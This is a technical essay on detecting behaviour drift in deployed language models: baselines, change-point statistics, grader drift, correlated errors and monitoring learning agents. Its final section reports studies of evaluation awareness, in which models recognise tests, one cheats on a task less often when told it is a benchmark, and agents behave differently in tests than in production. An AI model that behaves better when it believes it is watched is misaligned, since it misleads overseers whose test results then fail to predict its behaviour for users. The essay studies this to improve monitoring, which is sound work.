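A wrong baseline can make a drift look nearly certain when none has happened. Suppose an operator sends 200 prompts in one day, counts 10 bad answers and takes 5% as the baseline. The true rate is 7.5% and never changes, but a model with that rate gives 10 or fewer bad answers on about one day in nine. The operator then records 30 more days, with an average of 15 bad answers a day, and analyses them using the rates from the ten-day example, 5% before a drift and 10% after it.

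A day with 15 bad answers is about 1.5 times as probable at 10% as at 5%. After 30 such days, the data are about 139,000 times as probable under a drift from day 1 as under no drift. Averaging over all 30 possible onsets gives a Bayes factor of about 14,200, which raises a 1% prior probability of drift to 99.3%. The ten-day example, where the counts actually rose, gave the same probability. Waiting makes the error worse, because after 60 days the ratio for day 1 is about 19 billion.

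Day 1 is the most likely onset, at 33%, and each later day has about two-thirds of the probability of the day before. This is a warning sign, because a drift that began during the record would normally produce a peak somewhere inside it. A peak on day 1 can mean that the model drifted before the record began, as in the last section, or that the baseline estimate was too low. We can't tell from the 30 counts which explanation is right, since both predict the same counts.

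In this example, underestimating the baseline becomes a serious error once the true rate passes about 7.2%, because an average day then counts as evidence for drift. Below that rate, it only makes false alarms more common. Overestimating the baseline makes false alarms less common but real drifts harder to detect.

### Longer baselines and uncertain ones

Ten bad answers out of 200 are compatible with any rate from roughly 3% to 9%. Twenty days of data, or 4,000 answers, would narrow this range a great deal. If the true rate were 7.5%, an estimate of 5% from that many answers would be six standard errors too low, which practically never happens.

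An operator who has only one day of baseline data can at least include the uncertainty in the calculation, by using a beta prior with a = 10 and b = 190 to represent that day's counts. With the earlier rough prior on the drifted rate (a = 2, b = 18), the ratio for a drift from day 1 then falls from 139,000 to about 1. The Bayes factor over all onsets falls to about 0.2, so the 30 days are now evidence against a drift.

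This protection reduces sensitivity. In the ten-day example, a baseline from twenty earlier days gave a Bayes factor of 500 and an 84% probability of drift. With a baseline from one earlier day, the Bayes factor was a little over 20 and the probability just under 20%. Pooling baselines across endpoints, as the sex-ratio model does across countries, recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

The operator can also allow a margin around the baseline. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors quality scores between 0 and 1 and tests only whether they have fallen more than 0.05 below their estimated healthy level, so that small errors in the estimate do not cause alarms. The operator could similarly set the baseline at 7.5% instead of 5%. Each day at 10% would then provide 0.8 nats of evidence instead of 4.1, so a real drift would take about five times as long to detect.

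### A baseline that already contains the drift

If the model drifts during the baseline period, the baseline will be wrong, and collecting more data afterwards will not correct it. Suppose the operator sets the baseline by averaging twenty days, but the rate of bad answers rose from 5% to 10% on day 11. The baseline will be 7.5%. If the operator is looking for a doubling, to 15%, each later day with 20 bad answers out of 200 will count as evidence against drift, by about 4 to 1. The operator can catch this error by running the change-point calculation on the baseline period before using it.

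If the drift began before the first baseline day, the score stays at 10% and the probability of drift stays low. When the provider repairs the fault, a calculation that detects changes in either direction will count the repair as the drift. Only older evidence can reveal the mistake, such as stored answers from before the drift or a dated version of the model that the provider still serves.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) faced both problems in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They used AI-text detectors to estimate how much of the web contains text that language models wrote or edited. Their sample was 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They set their main detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed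 English with another language. An analyst who trusted the 1% figure would have concluded that about 5% of English-only pages already contained AI text in 2019 to 2021.

They therefore measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, which come from the same population as the later ones. These were probably clean, since few people were publishing AI text then. Any AI text in the old pages would count as detector error and push later estimates down. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged. An operator could test a baseline the same way, by having a better grader re-mark a sample of answers from the baseline period.

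### Errors that prompts share within a day

The binomial formula treats the 200 answers on a given day as 200 separate pieces of evidence. If something affects all of them at once, they are worth less. With a correlation of ρ between any two answers, the variance of the count is larger than the binomial variance by a factor of:

1 + (N − 1) × ρ

With 200 prompts a day and a correlation of only 0.01 between results from the same day, the variance of the daily rate is 2.99 times what it would be if the results were independent. This correlation is equivalent to the underlying rate varying from day to day around its 5% average with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

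Tripling the variance divides the logarithm of a likelihood ratio by about three, so the ratio becomes roughly its cube root. In the ten-day example, the ratio for an onset on day 7 falls from 80,000 to about 43. Applying the same correction to every onset cuts the Bayes factor from 13,470 to about 13 and the probability of drift from 99.3% to 12%. The estimated start date changes less. Day 7 is still the most likely onset, but days 6 to 8 now have 77% of the probability instead of 98%.

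Shared errors have several plausible sources. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds the results. The differences between processors mentioned earlier are another possible source, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers might switch to lighter models at peak times. Two hundred prompts sent at the same time run under the same load, and perhaps on the same few machines, so they can share these errors.

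Rounding alone may have little effect on the share of bad answers, so the correlation of 0.01 is an illustration. The operator can estimate the real correlation from the variance of daily counts of bad answers over a stable period. If 5% of answers are bad and the answers are independent, that variance is 9.5. If the observed variance is 28, the correlation is about 0.01.

Sending more prompts at once barely helps. The effective number of independent answers is N divided by the factor above, which gives 67 for 200 prompts, 91 for 1,000, and never more than 100. This weakens the earlier case for sending 1,000 prompts a day to date an onset precisely. Spreading the prompts out works better. If the disturbances are short, 200 prompts sent in eight groups of 25 at different hours are worth about 161 independent answers.

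The calculation also needs a wider distribution for the daily count. The beta-binomial with a fresh rate each day is the right model here, although it was wrong for a constant unknown rate. The correlation between outcomes on the same day is 1 / (a + b + 1), so a = 4.95 and b = 94.05 give an average rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.01.

Correlated questions cause a similar problem. Kaplan found that correlation among paraphrases of the same question increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold, and therefore treated each question and its paraphrases as one unit when computing intervals.

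### Patterns across days

Errors on neighbouring days can also be correlated. If each day's deviation from the baseline includes half of the previous day's deviation, the variance of an average over many days is three times what it would be if the days were independent. A few bad days in a row are then much weaker evidence of a lasting change.

Some of these patterns repeat daily or weekly. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) tested one dated version of GPT-4o repeatedly on the same physics task. Its average score varied noticeably between days of the week, and the hourly pattern differed from one weekday to another. Weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean. The serving software can change under a fixed version name, but updates don't easily explain a cycle that repeats every week.

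Suppose an operator estimates a 5% baseline rate of bad answers from weekday data, but the weekend rate is 8%. If Saturday and Sunday each have 16 bad answers, the likelihood ratio for a drift that began on Saturday is about 10. An ordinary Monday with 10 bad answers lowers it to about 0.35. A probability of drift that rises every weekend and falls sharply every Monday is a sign that the baseline omits a weekly cycle.

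The simplest remedy is to learn the baseline over whole weeks and compare each Saturday with other Saturdays. Sending prompts at the same hour every day removes the daily cycle but not the weekly one. For irregular waves, the operator can add a fluctuation term like the one in the sex-ratio model. A cruder option is to scale the alarm to past variation, as log probability tracking does.

*GardenBench* (2026), a daily benchmark, shows how easily such fluctuation can be mistaken for drift. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's accuracy varied a little from day to day, but no model consistently improved or declined. Two DeepSeek models varied the most. The paper suggests that models may both improve and degrade after release, but unchanged models with noisy scores would produce the same results.

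### A grader that changes

An operator who grades answers with another language model, usually called an AI judge, needs that model to stay the same too. Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly marks 0.5% of good ones as bad. If 5% of all answers are bad, the judge marks 5.0% as bad. The judge's provider then updates it, and it begins to mark 5% of good answers as bad. The total share marked as bad rises to 9.3%. The change-point calculation will detect a drift and date it correctly, but the drift is in the judge, not the deployed model.

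Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma judge was stricter by about the same amount on a specially built test set. On ordinary proposals, the Gemma difference was only a third as large and could have been due to chance. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

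They distinguish three kinds of failure, which call for different repairs:

- The scale shifts, so scores rise or fall while the ranking stays the same. The operator can recalibrate.
- The ranking changes. No correction to the old scores can recover the new ones, so the operator has to re-score the old answers.
- The judge stops telling good answers from bad ones. The operator should not use it.

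The last failure is the most dangerous for drift monitoring, because a judge that gives every answer the same grade produces a record that shows no change even when the model drifts. Reading the judge's explanations might not reveal the problem, since the Mistral judge still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal before giving the usual score. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known examples before it scores anything important. These examples should come from the operator's own task, since the same Mistral version still separated good from bad in code reviews.

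Li's method checks for judge changes throughout monitoring. The operator sets aside a fixed group of answers with human grades, called anchors, and has the current judge re-grade them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can systematically move its grades away from the human ones. One betting test tracks that gap, while the main test tracks the product's scores. The method attributes the change to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test or within a set window after it, and to the product if only the main test raises an alarm.

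In Li's experiments, the method classified a switch from one Gemini version to another as judge drift, rather than a change in the product, in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to attribute because it also set off the main test. With a window of 300 items, the method attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second set of data. An ordinary significance test, repeated on the anchors at every step, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs without drift.

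If the anchors don't reveal a change in the judge quickly, the rule first attributes that change to the product. It also attributes the change to the judge whenever both tests raise an alarm close together, so it can miss a real drift that coincides with a judge update. An operator who gets that result should re-grade recent answers with the old judge, if it is still available.

### A changing mix of users

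When an operator scores live conversations, a larger share of difficult questions can raise the rate of bad answers even if the model hasn't changed, as in the first section's rise from 4% to 7%. The sign of this is that the overall rate changes while the rate for each kind of question stays the same. The operator can correct for it by computing the rate separately for each kind of question and combining the rates with fixed weights. In the first section's example, weighting difficult questions at their original 15% gives 4% both before and after the change.

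Visokay and colleagues used the same idea to find out where the growth in AI text came from. The total rose by 21.7 percentage points after December 2021, and the least connected sites, those in the bottom two of six tiers, contributed 17.1 of those points. Of the 17.1, 15.7 came from more AI text within the tiers and only 1.4 from the tiers' growing share of pages. The method works only for groups the analyst can identify, so if customers begin to ask harder questions within the "difficult" group, the weighted score will still rise.

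A new mix of conversations can also change how well a judge performs. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge agrees less and less with people because the conversations have changed. Freezing the judge cannot prevent this, and old anchors may not reveal it because they represent the old conversations. The operator therefore also needs people to grade some recent answers. *PromptOps* also warns that revising a judge's prompt to fix known mistakes can introduce new ones, so each revision changes the measurement.

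### When a detector's errors and a real change look the same

The study of AI text on the web shows what happens when nobody can check the detector against recent examples. The share of pages that a detector flags depends on three unknowns:

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

Here θ is the true share of pages with AI text, and sensitivity is the share of those pages that the detector catches. With a false positive rate of 4.5%, the detector flags about 20% of pages if the true share is 24% and the sensitivity is 70%, but also if the true share is 28% and the sensitivity is 61%. Running the detector on more pages will not show which pair is correct.

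Visokay and colleagues expected their detectors' error rates to change as new language models appeared. Their model lets each rate shift once, after the clean period. The prior keeps the shifts small, especially for sensitivity, because only the prior separates a change in sensitivity after 2021 from a change in the amount of AI text. The table shows how much the estimate for August 2026 depends on what the model allows to change.

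| Assumption about the detectors | Estimated share of pages with AI text |
|---|---|
| Error rates shift once (the published estimate) | 23.6% |
| Error rates never change | 27.7% |
| Only the error rates change, and the true share stays constant | 5.2% |
| False positive rate wanders gradually (small pilot sample) | 9% to 22% |

The data rule out some of these accounts. Constant detector error rates fit much worse than a single shift in those rates. A constant true share of AI text fits far worse still, and would require the main detector to be worse than chance on English pages. But the pilot data could not distinguish a single shift from gradual wandering, and under gradual wandering the estimate depended mainly on how fast the detector was allowed to change. The growth in AI text is therefore well supported, but the estimate of the exact amount depends on an assumption about the detectors.

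Estimated dates depend on that assumption too. Across reasonable versions of the model, the snapshot in which pages mixing English with another language overtook pages without English varied from August 2025 to April 2026. Visokay and colleagues decline to link the crossing to any event, which seems right.

Adding a second detector of a different kind made the estimate more stable. English pages had two detectors, and the estimate for English-only pages stayed between 32.2% and 33.6% in all versions that included both detector shifts and a trend over time. Pages without English had only one, and their estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial detector out of the model because it tended to miss the same pages as their main one, which comes from the same developer.

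An operator has the same problem if both the AI model and the judge drift gradually, and a longer record of scores will not solve it. But unlike people who study the web, the operator can usually grade some recent answers by hand.

### Four ways to hold the measurement still

Fixed prompts, frozen judges, re-scored answers and control models each guard against different changes.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What can still go wrong |
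|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | A change in what users ask | The judge changes, or the prompts stop representing real use |
| A frozen judge, run by the operator | A silent update to the judge | The judge handles new kinds of answer badly |
| Re-scoring old answers with the current judge | A change in how the judge grades those answers | The old answers lack the features that now confuse the judge |
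| An unchanged control model | Changes in the judge, the prompts or the operator's software | The control does not share the provider's load and hardware |

Re-scoring takes little work if the operator has kept the replies. Kaplan scored 600 replies twice with the same judge and got the same label 98.5% of the time, so a large disagreement on old replies would suggest that the judge has changed. Kaplan also advises keeping every reply so that a better judge can score the whole record later. Re-scoring everything with one judge removes any jump in the series caused by a change of judge.

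As a control, the operator can run an open-weight model on its own hardware every day, with the same prompts and judge it uses for the deployed model. If both models' scores rise on the same day, the cause is probably the measurement. Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session as a control. Its scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the control should run on fixed hardware.

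Subtracting the control's score from the monitored model's can reduce noise or add to it. If two models each have a 5% rate and a correlation of 0.01 between answers from the same day, the variance of a single model's count is about 28. If the errors shared by a day's answers come from the judge and affect both models equally, they cancel, and the variance of the difference is about 19. If they come from the provider's servers, the control adds its own noise without cancelling any, and the variance rises to about 38. It is therefore better to use the control as a separate check until the operator knows where the noise comes from.

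Kaplan argues that a judge's constant biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change. This is true of a constant offset, but a judge that misses some harmful answers also understates the drift. Kaplan's medical classifier recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful. Even without false positives, it would measure a real rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10% as a rise from 3.9% to 7.7%.

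### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Many changes in users' requests do no damage, and an operator may not want an alarm for those. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that tries to flag a shift only if it makes a classifier less accurate, without knowing the correct answers. It works in three steps:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a distribution of possible predictions instead of a single one.
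2. Take many samples of normal data that the classifier did not train on. For each sample, draw several alternative sets of predictions and record the largest share that differs from the classifier's usual predictions.
3. Do the same for new data. Raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the normal samples.

The idea is that alternative versions of a classifier that agree on familiar cases will disagree more on cases it handles badly.

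Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where a shift was known to reduce accuracy. With 50 new cases, it detected the shift in 69% of tests on heart-disease records, 74% on everyday photographs and 99% on slides of lymph-node tissue. With 10 cases, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than its competitors on small samples.

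They also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A classifier trained on data from before 2018 remained about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. Another classifier, trained on adults aged 18 to 52, became less accurate when tested on groups with increasing proportions of older patients, and D3M detected the shift. These results support the main claim that D3M can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

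D3M's mathematical guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the data shift and how the correct answers relate to the inputs. If all the alternative versions of a classifier made the same new mistake, they would not disagree more than before. D3M also needs a classifier that stays fixed while its inputs change, and access to that classifier's final layer. The operator of the customer-service assistant has neither, because the provider controls the model and may change it. D3M would be more useful for a classifier that the operator trains and runs, such as one that sorts incoming questions by topic before the assistant answers them.

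## When there is no fixed baseline to return to

The last section described errors in measuring an existing normal level of behaviour. Some systems have no such level, because their behaviour is supposed to change. With these systems, an operator who has a good grader and a correct calculation can still get a false alarm, or no alarm while the answers get worse.

Treating a departure from the baseline as a warning depends on four premises:

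1. The model behaved acceptably during the baseline period.
2. If nothing had gone wrong, its behaviour would have stayed the same.
3. The behaviour score has left the baseline.
4. The model behaves in use as it does on the operator's test prompts.

If all four hold, something has probably gone wrong for users. The change-point calculation supports only the claim that the score has left its baseline. In the ten-day example, it gave that claim a probability of 99.3%, but the operator still needs other reasons to believe the rest.

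### Planned updates

Suppose the provider of the customer-service assistant releases an improved version on the first of every month. The assistant's behaviour would then change even if nothing went wrong. If every release changes the score at least a little, the prior probability of a change within any full month is 1, and the formula gives a posterior of 1 whatever the counts are.

If only some releases move the score, an alarm can correctly signal a change and still be poor evidence of a fault. Suppose there are twelve releases a year, a quarter of them move the score enough to raise an alarm, and a fault does so once every two years. The operator then gets an average of 3.5 correct alarms a year, of which one in seven comes from a fault.

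The size and direction of the change are more useful here than its probability. The operator knows the release date, so they don't need to search for the onset. Suppose the assistant gave 100 bad answers out of 2,000 in the ten days before a release and 80 out of 2,000 in the ten days after it. With flat priors on both rates, the probability that the release lowered the rate is about 94%. The estimated fall is one percentage point, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.3.

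A change that occurs between releases is still a warning, and the operator can look for one by starting a new baseline at each release. Xie makes a similar recommendation for statistical guarantees, which may need to be suspended after a break in behaviour and rebuilt from new data. The new baseline needs more than one day of data, because a single day's baseline makes real drifts much harder to detect. If releases are monthly and the baseline takes twenty days to rebuild, the monitor is fully sensitive for only the last third of each month.

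The operator can shorten this period by keeping part of the old record. Dividing both numbers in the earlier twenty-day beta prior (a = 200, b = 3,800) by ten gives a prior that is still centred on 5% but has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. This prior assumes that the new version's rate will probably stay within about two percentage points of the old one's, which is reasonable for a minor update but not when the whole model is replaced.

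### Small steps that add up

Resetting the baseline reduces sensitivity. More seriously, each reset defines the new version's behaviour as normal, whether or not anyone has checked that it is acceptable. Small changes can then add up over many resets to a large change that nobody has examined.

Suppose each monthly release raises the rate of bad answers by half a percentage point, from the original 5% to 11% after a year. The table compares a moving baseline, which the operator resets at each release, with the original baseline and with a fixed limit of 8%. Each comparison uses evidence from one month of 200 prompts a day, with known rates and with counts equal to their averages.

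| Release | Rate of bad answers | Evidence of a rise since the previous release | Evidence of a rise since the original baseline | Probability that the rate exceeds 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.5 nats | 1.5 nats | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 7.0% | 1.2 nats | 23 nats | 0.2% |
| 7 | 8.5% | 1.0 nats | 65 nats | 93% |
| 12 | 11.0% | 0.8 nats | 172 nats | over 99.9% |

When each release is compared with the previous one, a month of data never multiplies the odds of a rise by as much as five. The evidence weakens over the year because daily counts vary more at higher rates, which makes a half-point step harder to detect. Sending more prompts would make each step visible, but an operator could detect all twelve and still dismiss each one as too small to matter.

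Comparison with the original baseline reveals the accumulated rise by the fourth release. But it would reveal a year of steady improvement just as clearly, so the operator cannot use it alone to decide whether to worry. The fixed limit directly tests whether the behaviour is acceptable, but someone has to justify setting it at 8%, for example by what the bad answers cost. At the earlier figures of 5,000 answers a day and $2 for each bad one, the limit allows losses of $800 a day.

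A limit alone is not enough either, because an overnight jump from 2% to 7.9% would pass. An operator can use the moving baseline to catch sudden faults and the limit to judge the current level. To catch slow accumulation, people can also review a sample of answers whenever the rate has moved two percentage points from its level at the last such review. In this example, the fourth release would trigger a review, three releases before the rate exceeded the limit. Comparisons over a year also require keeping the grader and prompts constant, which is harder than doing so for a month.

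### Agents that learn

An assistant that remembers past conversations or takes corrections from users can change every day, even without a new release. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a small group of such agents to find out what kind of baseline suits them.

Five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, shared a list of 50 questions. Forty had fixed answers. The other ten, like a question about today's weather, had answers that changed over time, with a 4% chance of changing at each step. Each agent started with the answers to ten questions and received updates only for the changing questions among those ten. To learn anything else, it had to ask the others. At each step, every agent picked another at random and asked it five questions, favouring the questions it had gone longest without asking. Before answering, the other agent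 looked up the three most relevant entries in its memory. It was instructed to say it did not know if none of them fitted.

Helm and colleagues compared two kinds of memory. Agents with static memory stored an answer only if they judged that they did not already have one. Agents with dynamic memory stored every substantive answer and gave recent ones more weight. Both groups answered the fixed questions almost perfectly. On the changing questions, the static agents soon fell to about 20% accuracy, while the dynamic agents remained much more accurate, though less consistent.

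The static agents were also the more stable group. Their answers settled quickly and then stayed the same, so a monitor that checked only for departures from past behaviour would not have flagged them, even though constant behaviour can be a fault when the environment is changing.

To monitor the whole group, Helm and colleagues turned the agents' answers into embeddings, measured how much the answers differed between steps, and reduced those differences to one number per step. They then applied Shewhart's alarm, with limits based on the average and standard deviation over a reference period. The dynamic agents repeatedly set off the alarm just by learning when the reference period was fixed at steps 100 to 300, but mostly stayed within the limits when it moved to cover the latest 200 steps.

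Helm and colleagues prove that the moving reference period has a drawback. After a lasting shift, the new behaviour gradually fills the reference period. Once the period contains only the new behaviour, an alarm is no more likely than it was before the shift.

A moving baseline absorbs drift quickly when its window is short. Suppose the limit is three standard deviations above the average of the last twenty days, and the daily count of bad answers rises from about 10 to 20. On the first day of the rise, the limit is about 19, so a count of 20 raises an alarm. Once that day enters the reference period, the limit rises to about 22, and a second day with 20 bad answers raises it to about 24. An operator who dismisses the first alarm as a bad day may therefore not get another. CUSUM does better, but with a moving baseline its evidence of drift also stops accumulating once the window contains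 only drifted days.

Helm and colleagues also show that a moving baseline can miss harmful change if it is gradual enough. They conjecture, so far without proof, that no monitor can allow all legitimate learning and still detect every harmful drift. The simulated agents were simple, used the same model and could all reach one another, so real deployments may behave differently. The chart used the complete record, including later steps, to calculate the number for each step. A live monitor would not have the later steps, so it would need a reference period to fix the scale in advance.

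Measuring the static agents' accuracy revealed the failure that a comparison with their past behaviour would have missed. An operator can also keep an answer key up to date and score the agent against it, but only where somebody knows the right answers. This checks whether the answers are right without assuming that behaviour should stay the same. If the shop changes its returns policy, the correct answer changes that day, and an agent that repeats last month's answer loses a point.

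The operator can also send the same prompts to the agent with its memory and to a copy with an empty memory. If bad answers become more common in both, the cause is more likely to be the underlying model or its tools. If they become more common only in the agent with its memory, it has probably learned something wrong.

### Estimating the time since the last change

Another approach is to estimate how long the current behaviour has lasted, rather than whether it has left one particular baseline. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an exact method for this. The method divides a record into any number of regimes, which are stretches with a constant level. Each day it computes the probability of every possible run length, which is the number of days in the current regime.

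The calculation needs a prior for the level of a new regime and a hazard, h, which is the chance that a new regime begins on a given day. Every possible run length has a weight. When a new count arrives, each old run either continues or ends:

weight of run r + 1 = weight of run r × (1 − h) × P(today's count, given the counts in that run)

weight of run 1 = sum of all the old weights × h × P(today's count, given only the prior)

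Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. The number of possible runs grows by one a day, but the operator can drop any with negligible probability.

Suppose the assistant has given 4,000 answers since the current regime began twenty days ago, and 200 of them were bad. The operator expects a new regime about once every thirty days, so h is 1/30. The operator uses the earlier rough prior, with a = 2 and b = 18, for the rate of bad answers in a new regime. On each of the next three days, 20 of the assistant's 200 answers are bad.

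On day 21, a count of 20 has a probability of 0.19% if the old regime continues and 2.7% if a new one has begun. The count is therefore about 14 times more likely under a new regime, but the prior odds of a new regime are only 1 to 29.

| Latest day | Old regime continues | Current regime began on day 21 | Current regime began later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 67% | 33% | not possible yet |
| 22 | 8% | 88% | 4% |
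| 23 | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |

The operator did not have to specify a baseline or a drifted rate in advance. If the provider fixes the fault next week, the method can start another run. It therefore avoids the misleading dates that a single-onset model gives when a fault comes and goes.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 magnetic readings from the drilling of a well. Each layer of rock has its own level, so the readings have no normal level to return to. The estimated run length dropped to zero at points that matched the visible jumps between layers. They also applied the method to the variability of daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and to the coal-mining disasters. These examples show that the calculation works on very different kinds of data, but Adams and MacKay report no count of false alarms or missed changes.

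The hazard can also depend on the age of the regime, which is useful when the provider releases on a schedule. If releases come 28 to 32 days apart, with each gap equally likely, the hazard is zero until the regime is 28 days old. It is 1/5 on day 28 and, if no release comes, rises to 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 over the next four days. An operator should use a small hazard instead of zero on all the other days, because a hazard of zero rules out unannounced changes however strong the evidence for them is.

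Adams and MacKay assume that the level of each regime is independent of the levels before it. This fits AI providers badly, because a provider that finds a fault often goes back to the previous version. A day with 10 bad answers is nearly four times as probable if the rate has returned to 5% as it is under the rough prior for a new regime. The standard method doesn't use earlier rates, so it recognises a rollback more slowly than it could.

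More seriously, run length does not show whether the present behaviour is acceptable. Sixty days at 10% bad answers and sixty days at 5% can give the same probabilities for the run length. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) identifies a similar problem in tracking forests, where keeping only the most recent change discards the earlier ones and, with them, the value of the current state.

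An operator can judge whether the current rate is too high by comparing it with the fixed limit of 8%. The method already keeps the counts for each possible run, so it can also estimate the current rate. After day 23, averaging over all the possible runs gives about a 95% probability that the rate exceeds the limit. This matches the probability that the regime began on day 21 only by coincidence. If the rate had fallen from 10% to 5%, the run would also be short, but the probability of exceeding the limit would be low.

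### Models that recognise tests

Even a stable score can mislead if a model behaves differently on test prompts than it does with users. Kaplan showed that reasoning can hide drift from a test. A separate problem is that a model may recognise the test, in which case its test behaviour may not represent its behaviour in use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*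 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring the second. A judge model looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 took the situation for a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing on whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. An operator cannot correct a test score without knowing both.

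Two experiments measured the effect on behaviour and got different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

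Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, which was positive if the stated purpose was correct and negative if it was wrong.

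The two results may be compatible. In the added sentence, peralice told the model both that it was in a test and that the test measured its behaviour, so the stated purpose may have caused the fall in cheating. Together, the two results suggest that an operator cannot assume that test scores overstate how well a model behaves.

The effect on a drift calculation could be large. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model treats 96% of the operator's test prompts as tests and still answers 5% of those badly, while its rate of bad answers on all other prompts, including customers', doubles to 10%. The rate the operator measures rises only to 5.2%. At 200 test prompts a day, that provides about 0.008 nats of evidence a day, so the operator would need roughly four months to multiply the odds of drift by 2.7.

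A model's measured behaviour can also change because it gets better at recognising tests. If a model cheats in 7% of runs when it recognises a test and 34% when it does not, an update that raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80% will lower its measured cheating rate from 29% to 12%. The change-point calculation would correctly date a large improvement in the score, but users would see no improvement.

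To check for this, the operator needs evidence from real use. Hsu and Arnesen have started to track the gap between tests and production. The operator of the customer-service assistant could grade 200 real answers a day with the grader it uses for the test prompts, and treat the difference between the two rates as a separate behaviour score. Real questions differ from the test prompts, so a constant difference is no cause for alarm. If the difference starts to grow, the operator should first correct for any change in the mix of questions. If the increase remains after that, results on the test prompts no longer represent the answers customers get, and the operator should rely on the graded real answers until the cause is known.
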